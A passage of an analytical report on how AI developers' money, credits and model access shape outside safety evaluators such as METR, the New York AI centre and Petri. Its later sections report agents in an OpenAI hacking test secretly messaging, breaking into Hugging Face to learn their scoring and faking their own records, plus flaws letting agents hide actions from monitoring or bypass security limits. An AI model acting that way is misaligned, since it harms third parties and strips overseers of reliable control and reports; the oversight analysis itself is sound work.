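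Ten days after Nvidia's announcement, the government set out a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative as part of its autumn Budget package, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic's contribution, reportedly up to £200 million, is in addition to this funding.

CNA described the companies' support as going to the initiative. The government specified, in a description that The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished as *Great Britain*, that the support will go to the lab, which will be an independent nonprofit and not part of the AI Security Institute. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support, so only Anthropic's figure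 is stated as a maximum. Google DeepMind offered joint research and said that it would "look to provide" access to its models, which commits it to very little.

The government did not say there how long the credits last, what happens to unused ones, who will own what the lab makes with them, or whether either company may review the lab's publications. Without a duration, the yearly value of the £200 million can't be calculated. It would be about £67 million over three years, roughly the institute's whole budget, or £20 million over ten.

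On paper, the companies are the main funders, supplying two-thirds of the lab's £300 million. But if their £200 million is a list price, and the credits are worth 40% of it to the lab as in the earlier example, they contribute £80 million, less than the government's £100 million. The government's money is also the only part that can certainly pay for laboratory equipment and vaccine trials. Even counted in full, Anthropic's £100 million is about $134 million, or around 1% of the more than $12 billion that CNA says the company spent on its operations last year.

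Trusted access may matter more to the lab than the credits do. Developers block many questions about dangerous biology, and a scientist working on a vaccine against a dangerous virus has to ask some of them. OpenAI will give the lab access through its biodefence programme. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the programme as a way for trusted partners to use OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model for defence. A lab that builds its detection system around one company's restricted model can't easily switch to another model if that company changes its rules.

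The conflict of interest is milder than in a benchmark or an audit, because the lab's job is to detect outbreaks and speed up treatments, not to grade its donors' models. The AI Security Institute remains responsible for testing those models for biological dangers. A conflict could still arise if the lab's scientists believed a donor's model was making biological attacks easier, because they would have to criticise a company whose models they used every day.

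People also move between the government and its donors. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). There is no sign that he did anything improper or worked on the lab while in government. But officials who negotiate gifts can also hope for a future job, although discussions of conflicts of interest usually focus on the staff who run tests. The government plans a scientific advisory committee for the lab with members from universities, industry and charities. It had not named them in October, so it was not yet known whether the donors would have seats.

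### The Alignment Project

The institute handles company money most directly through the Alignment Project, a fund for research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. The fund had more than £27 million by February 2026, when it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund planned a second round for that summer.

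OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, or about a fifth. The rest came from Microsoft and other supporters, including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropic funders, an Australian government department, and two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The government announced no other backer's share, so it is unclear how much of the fund came from companies. The four companies' combined share would be over 80% if Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic each gave as much as OpenAI, but not much above 20% if those three gave token amounts.

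The Alignment Project is a pooled fund. Renaissance Philanthropy, also a listed backer, administers OpenAI's contribution, and the institute oversees the programme through its existing grant-making process. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that its money would only increase the number of approved projects the fund could afford, and would not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. Grants usually run from £50,000 to £1 million. At an average of £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 grants.

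OpenAI's promise is useful because outside researchers can quote it if the company breaks it, but it covers only the choice of projects. Neither the government's announcement nor OpenAI's statement specifies who owns the results or whether backers see them before publication. Much of the research is in fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, where academics normally publish their papers and ownership matters less than it would for a secret set of test questions. It could matter more for software, or for a training method that a developer wanted to use first.

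The government says that an expert advisory board leads the project. Most of its seven members work at universities, but one is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and another runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Google DeepMind is not listed as a backer, so a company can have an employee on the board without backing the project. People from such organisations may well be the best judges of the proposals. A published rule that members stand aside when a proposal concerns their employer would address most of the conflicts of interest.

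The fund puts the institute in an awkward position, because the institute distributes money from companies whose models it tests. But OpenAI's contribution gives it little power over the institute. If OpenAI withdrew its £5.6 million, the fund would support perhaps a dozen fewer projects, and the institute could still pay its staff. Losing access to OpenAI's models would hurt the institute far more.

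The grants also take up staff time, because the scientists who mentor the grant holders are the same scarce people who test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry about overstretching them and say the institute should avoid, for example, becoming a research funder, though it had already been funding research for months when they wrote that.

### How the gifts compare with public spending

Nvidia's gift goes to researchers, so it should be compared with the public money researchers receive, not with the institute's budget. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science and research breakthroughs*. That averages £400 million a year, though it covers all AI research, not only safety.

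| Support | Who receives it | Form | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's regular budget | AI Security Institute | Public money | About £66 million a year |
| October 2026 increase | AI Security Institute | Public money | £120 million, no period given |
| UK Research and Innovation's AI funding | AI research and related work | Public money | About £400 million a year |
| Nvidia's pledge | Researchers who study AI agents | Computing power | About £37 million a year for five years |
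| Government funding for the biosecurity lab | AI Biosecurity Lab | Public money | £100 million, no period given |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's support | AI Biosecurity Lab | Credits, model access and technical help | Up to £200 million, no period given |
| Alignment Project | Alignment researchers in eight countries | Grants and computing power | Over £27 million, no period given |

Nvidia's gift, as Nvidia values it, equals about 9% of what UK Research and Innovation spends on AI each year. It is probably a much larger share of what Britain spends on the safety of AI agents, but none of these budgets lists that spending separately. If Nvidia's final terms turned out to be bad, the government could replace the computing power for about £37 million a year, or less if Nvidia has overvalued it. The government could not buy a replacement for early access to a developer's unreleased model, because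 only the developer can supply it.

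## Facilities and tools handed to public or nonprofit owners

A company that pays for a test or facility can keep it, as OpenAI kept the FrontierMath questions, or give it to a public body or nonprofit. The new owner can then decide who uses it, on what terms, and whether to change it. If OpenAI had given the questions to Epoch, Epoch could have shown them to another evaluator without written permission.

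A funder can keep influence after it gives up ownership. It can limit the gift to certain purposes, or add a clause that returns the property if the new owner breaks the terms. The new owner may also depend on the funder for money to run the facility or for models to test.

### The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research

In January 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, announced a research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). A group of donors led by Tom Secunda promised $30 million and SUNY promised $25 million, according to her office's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Secunda studied at Binghamton and co-founded Bloomberg LP, a financial data company.

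The $30 million is private philanthropy, not a gift from an AI developer. Secunda's position therefore differs from that of OpenAI, which paid for a test and then used it on its own models. But the governor's office did not name the other donors in its announcement, so readers cannot check whether any of them has a large stake in an AI company.

Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* describes the donors' $30 million as operating money for the centre's leaders, researchers and research. The state's $25 million would fund a permanent building and equipment. The university called this state money "proposed" and said the centre would use temporary premises while it sought the funding. In November, Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) still counted the $25 million as part of the centre's funding.

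On these figures, the donors supply about 55% of the $55 million and the state about 45%. The figures exclude computing power, which will come from Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities with a $500 million computing facility in Buffalo. About $340 million of that is public money and $160 million is private, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). If the state's share of Empire AI counts as support for the centre, the public contributes more than the donors, but how much more depends on how much computing time the centre gets.

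The state will almost certainly own the permanent building, since state money would pay for it and it would stand on a state campus. Binghamton University has not said so directly. Its *AI Responsibility and Research* describes the centre as "housed at" the university, which does not establish who holds the legal title.

The clearest condition in the January announcement came from the state rather than the donors. In return for the building money, Binghamton agreed to match its branding more closely to SUNY's name and logo, which does not affect how anyone tests AI.

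Secunda had earlier offered Binghamton $5 million for AI research on the condition that the state legislature approve Empire AI, the student newspaper Pipe Dream reported. He leads the centre's donors and now also chairs the board of Empire AI, which supplies the centre's computing power. He has no obvious reason to want a particular test result, but a quarrel with him could put both the money and the computing at risk.

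### Who runs the centre and who works there

In January, the plan was for SUNY and Binghamton to run a national search for the centre's leaders. When Hochul announced the start of its work on 10 November, it had two interim directors, Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research. Both come from private universities that belong to Empire AI. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) names them but does not identify who appointed them. In January, the governor's office neither described nor ruled out a role for the donors in choosing leaders.

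Press reports differ on whether the centre will employ the scientists. Hell Gate wrote that it will "employ" about 80 of them, while Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says more than 80 New York scientists "will contribute". Engadget's version is more plausible, because if each scientist costs $200,000 a year, 80 of them would cost $16 million a year and use up the whole $30 million gift in less than two years. Most of the 80 will probably keep their university jobs and work part-time on the centre's projects.

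This would partly protect the scientists, because a professor at Columbia would not lose her job if a donor stopped paying. But she might accept money or credits from a developer for her other research, so the centre would need conflict-of-interest rules that cover people it does not employ.

Besides testing AI, the centre will train AI safety experts and study how AI can advance scientific discovery, according to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. Binghamton's examples of its AI research include work on cyberbullying, clickbait and robots that help visually impaired people. Money spent on these worthwhile subjects would not pay for tests of frontier models.

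A public owner also has its own interests. Binghamton University expects the centre to attract talent and investment to the region, and Hochul's office wants it to attract AI talent to the state. A state trying to attract AI companies might not welcome a damning report about one of them. A published rule that the centre's scientists decide what to publish, without approval from the governor's office or the donors, would help.

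### No right to unreleased models

Hochul said that the centre would test "the world's most powerful AI systems", but it has no legal right of access to unreleased models. Engadget pointed out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, does not change this for unreleased models.

The RAISE Act gives the centre more documents to review. From January 2027, large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks (their plans for managing dangerous capabilities) and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that fail to comply could face civil penalties. Hell Gate reported that the centre's researchers will assess the frameworks, which is different from testing the models themselves.

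Empire AI's computers are not enough to test every leading model, because researchers can run a model on their own machines only if they have its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Some developers publish their models' weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their leading models private. To test one of these models, the centre would have to send questions to the developer's computers through an ordinary customer account, usually with the model's safety filters on. A centre with only customer access could not have tested Mythos while Anthropic kept it from the public.

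Developers could still offer early access voluntarily, as they do to the UK AI Security Institute. The centre plans to work with industry, and Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* lists industry partners among those attending its first conference, in November 2026. This access would probably come with terms on secrecy and publication.

Researchers can use published models, rather than unreleased ones, for much of the planned work on formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as specified. Morrisett told CBS News (*Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*) that the centre could adapt these methods to stop agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

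### Wages and hiring terms for a testing facility's building

A funder that pays for a building can attach conditions about the workers who build it. In the United States, this is often a project labour agreement, a contract with unions that covers a whole construction project. These agreements typically set wages and benefits, send hiring through the unions, and ban strikes and lockouts. Some also reserve jobs for apprentices or local people.

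AI companies have reason to deal with construction unions because they need many electricians and other skilled workers. In August 2026, Zito praised Meta in *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* for recognising that AI's future requires investment in the building trades. That partnership concerns data centres, not safety-testing facilities. A company paying for a testing laboratory could ask for similar terms, but they would affect the laboratory's cost and opening date much more than its findings.

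The extra cost could still matter to a small evaluator. Suppose a laboratory costs $25 million to build, labour makes up 40% of that, and the agreement raises labour costs by a tenth. That adds $1 million, enough to pay five scientists $200,000 each for a year. A ban on strikes might save some of this by preventing delays.

Binghamton University mentions no union, wage or local-hiring terms in its published answers about the New York centre. Secunda's group also has less reason than Meta to ask for them, because its money pays for staff and research, while the state's pays for construction.

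State law could impose wage terms regardless of what the donors want. Section 220 of New York's Labor Law requires contractors on public works to pay the "prevailing wage", an official rate of pay and benefits, usually based on union contracts, for each trade and area. In a 2013 case about repairs to New York City's boats, the state's highest court held that for the rule to apply, a public agency must be a party to the contract, public funds must pay for construction-like work, and the result must mainly benefit the public. If SUNY uses the $25 million of state money to hire a builder, the rule very likely applies.

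A building that donors paid for entirely would be a harder case because of the public funds test, even if SUNY owned it and signed the contract. If the donors built it themselves and then gave it to the university, a separate section of the law, 224-a, could apply. It covers many private projects, with some exemptions, that cost more than $5 million and get at least 30% of their cost from public funds, which would be $7.5 million for a $25 million building.

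### Anthropic's transfer of Petri

In May 2026, Anthropic handed control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). Petri tests how AI models behave, using an "auditor" model to put the model under test through simulated situations and a "judge" model to score the transcripts for problems such as deception or helping with harmful requests.

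Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a trial of the auditing tool on 14 frontier models, using 111 seed instructions that tell the auditor what kind of situation to create. Anthropic has since used the tool on every new Claude model, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. A public institute was therefore testing models, including Anthropic's, with a tool Anthropic controlled.

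Anthropic said that the transfer would help keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. It compared the move to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Part of Petri | What the transfer changed |
|---|---|
| Code | Little, because Anthropic had already released it as open source in October 2025 |
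| Maintenance | Meridian took over development |
| Control of changes | Meridian should now decide what goes into new versions, though Anthropic did not spell this out |
| Name | Anthropic did not say who owns it |
| Money for upkeep | Anthropic did not say who pays |

Control of changes is the most valuable item in the table. Suppose Petri's judge reads 1,000 transcripts from a model and flags 60 as deceptive, including 25 borderline cases such as misleading half-truths. If a new version excludes borderline cases, the count falls to 35, and the model looks over 40% less deceptive although its behaviour has not changed. A developer that controls the tool could make such a change just before testing its own new model. There is no sign that Anthropic ever did this, and because the code is open, outsiders could have noticed.

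Because the code is open, anyone who dislikes a change can also copy the old version and maintain it separately. But most users will probably follow whichever version carries the Petri name. If Anthropic still owns that name, it might be able to take it back after a dispute, and Meridian would then have to persuade users to follow it to a renamed tool.

Meridian and other users still depend on developers for the capable models that Petri needs as auditor and judge. Many of the most capable models belong to the companies under test. An evaluator that used one Claude model to judge another would be relying on Anthropic to evaluate its own product. The evaluator can reduce this problem by having judge models from different developers score the same transcripts and comparing the scores.

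The more realistic tests need even more cooperation. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. An add-on called Dish makes a test harder to spot by using the model's real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the real scaffold around it. A developer can keep both private, so outsiders may have to ask for them. Petri 3.0, which Anthropic released with the transfer, also works with Bloom, a tool for studying particular behaviours in depth. Anthropic called Bloom "our other open-source alignment tool" and did not say that Meridian would take it over.

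A developer could train its model on Petri's published seed instructions, as with any public test. An evaluator can write its own instructions and keep them secret, but it has to pay for that work itself.

### Owning a facility without the money to run it

Suppose a developer gives a nonprofit a testing laboratory worth $50 million. The laboratory costs $8 million a year to run, and the nonprofit can raise $3 million from other sources. The developer offers the remaining $5 million but decides each year whether to renew it.

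The nonprofit owns everything, but the developer could force it to stop most of its tests by not renewing its funding. Selling the laboratory would raise money but end all the tests. The nonprofit's position would depend heavily on how the $5 million a year was paid.

| How the developer supports running costs | What it pays at the start | The nonprofit's yearly budget if the developer then stops paying |
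|---|---|---|
| A grant it can renew each year | $5 million | $3 million from the second year |
| Five years' support in advance | $25 million | $8 million for five years, then $3 million |
| An endowment that the nonprofit invests | $125 million | $8 million for as long as the investments last |

If the nonprofit can safely spend 4% of its investments each year, an endowment large enough to make it permanently independent of the developer costs two and a half times as much as the laboratory. Paying for five years' support in advance costs much less, and it gives the nonprofit time to publish an unwelcome result and look for other funders before the money runs out.

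The New York centre faces a milder version of this problem. If it spends $6 million a year, the donors' $30 million will last five years. If it invested the gift and spent 4% a year, it would have $1.2 million a year, enough for six scientists at $200,000 each. Binghamton calls the gift operating money, so the centre will probably spend it. Once the money ran out, SUNY would own a building and some equipment but would need new funding for staff. The legislature could provide it, or Secunda's group could give again. AI developers could also offer to pay, and the centre could refuse them more easily if the state had already promised to cover salaries.

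Petri is less vulnerable to this because it is open-source software. If Meridian ran out of money, another group could copy the code and keep developing it by paying for a few engineers and the models they use.

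## An evaluator that refuses fees but accepts access and credits: METR

METR pays its staff mainly from donations, so no AI company could close it by cutting its budget. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. This work requires access to unreleased models and internal records, which only the developers can provide.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

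METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that a model reads or writes, so free tokens are a form of credits. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided tokens and access, and rules out compensation for risk assessments. METR does earn a small part of its income from a regulator, through a contract to advise the European AI Office.

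METR has become stricter about gifts from developers' employees. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described METR as open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and stayed below half of its funding. According to its donation page, *Why donate?*, METR now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It had made this change by late 2026, but the page gives no date. Its position on fees and tokens has not changed.

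METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In a year like that, the old rule would have allowed nearly $6.8 million to come from employees of the companies it tested. Much of their wealth is likely to be in their employers' shares, so METR's income would have risen and fallen with the value of those companies. The words "at the direction of" also close a loophole in which an employee gives shares to a charitable fund and then asks the fund to pay METR.

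In this short form, the rule does not cover former employees or outside investors, who may also own shares in a developer. METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

### Who the donors are

METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run from the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for work by METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. That is more than its total contributions for 2024, so METR must have counted at least part of the money in later years. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the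 $13.6 million.

METR thanks more than a dozen donors by name, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the others have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invested early in Anthropic and DeepMind. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, used to run Google. METR also lists individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has owned Anthropic shares, and David Farhi, who has worked at OpenAI.

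These ties are much weaker than a contract with a developer. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for many years and is unlikely to want a gentle report on Anthropic. But METR's list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether donors with ties to AI companies gave 2% of its money or 40%, or whether losing one donor could force it to lay off half its staff.

METR responds to worries about its donors by saying that it relies on "a wide range" of them. Gifts through its main donation page are unrestricted, so those donors can't choose what it studies. But the Audacious Project funded METR specifically to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities.

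Donors could also push METR in the opposite direction from AI developers. People who give money because they fear that humanity will lose control of AI may prefer alarming results. At least one of METR's findings doesn't fit this pattern. Its randomised trial found that experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

### From secret pilots to published reports

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in late 2023. It ran its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and neither company had formally promised to consider the findings when deciding whether to release a model. METR later asked people not to call these tests audits, because they were informal pilots and it lacked the access needed for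 a proper evaluation.

By 2026, METR could publish its main conclusions, and developers' control had narrowed to the confidential evidence behind them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each of four companies a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use publicly, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR agreed to different terms with OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026.

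| Work | What METR could see | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | For GPT-4, several early versions, but not the one OpenAI released | Nothing without the developer's permission |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about their use | Its conclusions, with the non-public evidence that each company approved |
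| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Records of the agents' actions and messages, but not the main model involved | The scope and terms of the work, and anything else that OpenAI did not redact |

Access still requires a good deal of secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover unreleased models, its dealings with developers and its funding. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects developers from leaks and makes them more willing to share, but other METR staff may know too little about a project to notice if the researchers on it are being too lenient.

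### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages during an OpenAI test of their hacking skill, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate while its own inquiry was under way, and the two agreed terms on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out those terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, while Ryan Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits.

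#### What OpenAI left out of the scope

The day before the agreement, METR had published its view that outside investigators should find out whether particular training had caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR also saw value in a narrower one that would establish the basic facts sooner.

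OpenAI offered the narrower kind. It planned for two days on its premises and limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigation excluded the causes in training and OpenAI's planned fixes. It also excluded the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, though these may have been as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

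OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it had, because around 30–40% of the programs the agents had to attack could not be broken in the intended way, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. This conclusion suits OpenAI, since it shifts some of the blame to the test's designers. But Wijk and colleagues also pointed to the scale at which OpenAI ran the test, with tens of thousands of agents at once and some able to continue for days.

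#### How more access changed the findings

METR could ask OpenAI for data but could not search the company's systems. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), and then about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue with what it had if its report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

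During the second visit, METR checked how large the gaps were. It took 15 messages about the attack, searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited METR back for a third visit and gave it almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. Some were already in the earlier set, so METR had about 1,300 in total. This time, METR could identify the likely author of 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages.

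The extra data changed the findings. On the third visit, METR learned that some agents had faked parts of their own records, so that the transcripts did not match what the agents' commands had done. It eventually found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. If METR had published after the second visit, readers would not have known that the agents could do this.

METR had little money at stake during these three weeks. Its freedom to describe the gaps in the evidence probably affected which transcripts it received, whereas a fee probably would not have. OpenAI organised the third visit to deal with the prospect of a public report warning readers that most of the evidence was missing. A developer that cared less about the report's credibility could have left the gaps unfilled.

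#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Over several rounds between 2 and 24 August, OpenAI made redactions and commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of METR's report. METR made changes in response. It published the report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own, which METR had not seen in advance.

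Some of the redactions are easy to see. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed details of how it trained the main model.

METR stated on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is a useful safeguard. If OpenAI had removed an important finding and refused to let METR mention it, METR could have changed the statement to warn readers without revealing the finding. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

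Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their relationship with OpenAI affected the report. They worried that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their main claims. Their admission is direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that pays it nothing, though it is not proof that they hid something.

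The report still contains facts that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. OpenAI discovered in early July that agents were abusing the same internal software, and it wiped their messages on 6 July. It allowed the tests to restart the next day, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

#### Credits that could only buy one kind of help

The $400,000 in credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read transcripts too long for three people to read. OpenAI also raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigation would not have been possible in six days without this help.

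But Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. When METR used it to analyze transcripts, it often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, it failed to explain that an agent's misleading request to change Hugging Face's code was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol had deliberately misled it, but couldn't rule that out.

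Giving some of the same transcripts to another company's model and comparing the answers would have been an obvious check. Readers on LessWrong asked whether OpenAI had allowed this, and one pointed out that this was unclear from the report. OpenAI may have had good reason to refuse, because the other company might have had to process the transcripts, which contained OpenAI's secrets, on its own computers. Running a model with public weights on OpenAI's machines would have avoided this problem.

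#### Was the investigation independent?

One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could punish METR by withholding credits or not inviting it next time. The commenter praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for gaining good publicity without accepting the kind of scrutiny that American air-crash investigators can impose. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) supports the point about publicity, since it described METR and Redwood as "independent testing organizations".

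Another commenter objected to the short time, the narrow questions and the lack of access to the main model. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model. A third commenter replied that OpenAI had at least let METR return twice when the first data was inadequate.

The first critic is right about OpenAI's power but goes too far in dismissing the result. METR chose its own methods, reached conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI and told readers how OpenAI had limited its work. METR was independent in drawing its conclusions, only partly independent in deciding what to publish, and not independent in deciding what to investigate.

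### Does refusing fees make METR independent?

Refusing fees matters because it protects METR's survival. When METR wrote about the restart on 7 July, it did not have to consider its payroll, as an evaluator that earned half its income from OpenAI would have. METR could also pay to use publicly sold models if it lost its free credits. The $400,000 from this investigation is less than 1% of the $71 million that donors committed in 2026, and ten such investigations a year would cost $4 million. METR gives no total for the free tokens it uses, so its full bill might be much higher, but donors could still pay it.

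However, donors can't buy access to confidential transcripts or unreleased models, and neither could a pooled fund. If a developer stopped cooperating, METR would have only customer access to that developer's models, as the New York centre does.

METR reduces this risk by working with several developers. If one of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report refused to take part next time, METR could still report on the other three, and readers would notice the missing name. That might embarrass the company into staying. But a company with something serious to hide, which outsiders would most need to examine, might accept the embarrassment.

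So far, METR does not seem to have lost access because of its unwelcome findings. It told donors in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. One of its researchers had also spent three weeks inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, someone from an outside organisation who works temporarily within a developer. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's software for monitoring agents.

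Anthropic continued to work with METR, which published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November 2026. OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood employee test its monitoring for three weeks, and made a further agreement with METR in November. This continued cooperation is encouraging, but it is evidence only about the findings that METR published. It can't show whether METR softened others to keep its access.

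Developers also affect METR's hiring. Barnes said that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because a company's arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how it trained a model. METR therefore has to compete with those companies' salaries, and she described hiring as the main constraint on its work.

METR lists more than 25 technical staff. If each cost $1 million a year, $71 million would pay for less than three years of their work. If competition from developers doubled that cost, it would pay for less than a year and a half. METR told donors in 2026 that their support had helped it hire excellent researchers, so it can compete for now. But its staff can still hope for a job at a company they are assessing, even if that company pays METR no fee.

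## OpenAI's 2026 agreements with four outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic as an embedded evaluator of this kind. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators will see material that outsiders rarely see, but will have much less freedom than OpenAI's own researchers.

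### From the pledges to the agreements

Altman was responding to Anthropic's pledge, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter thezvi. Altman also had a public relations problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that his promise followed the disclosure of details about the Hugging Face attack, which had made many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

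It is hard to tell how far Anthropic has kept its own pledge. On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report raised fears that leading companies were close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones without human help, and some people called for new regulation. METR therefore had enough access to reach a conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed, but it is unclear whether METR had the same access as an employee, or whether Anthropic counts this work towards its pledge.

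OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

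OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. METR's Hugging Face investigation took place during the same weeks under better terms, which let METR mark where passages were missing.

On 22 September, ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such delays are normal for security flaws, because attackers also read reports. They make less sense for findings that attackers couldn't use, such as evidence that OpenAI ignored its own warnings. A long delay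 would also let the company announce a fix before anyone had heard of the problem.

### What each evaluator will do

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will send six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that demanding tests cannot provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened while OpenAI's staff used the models, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

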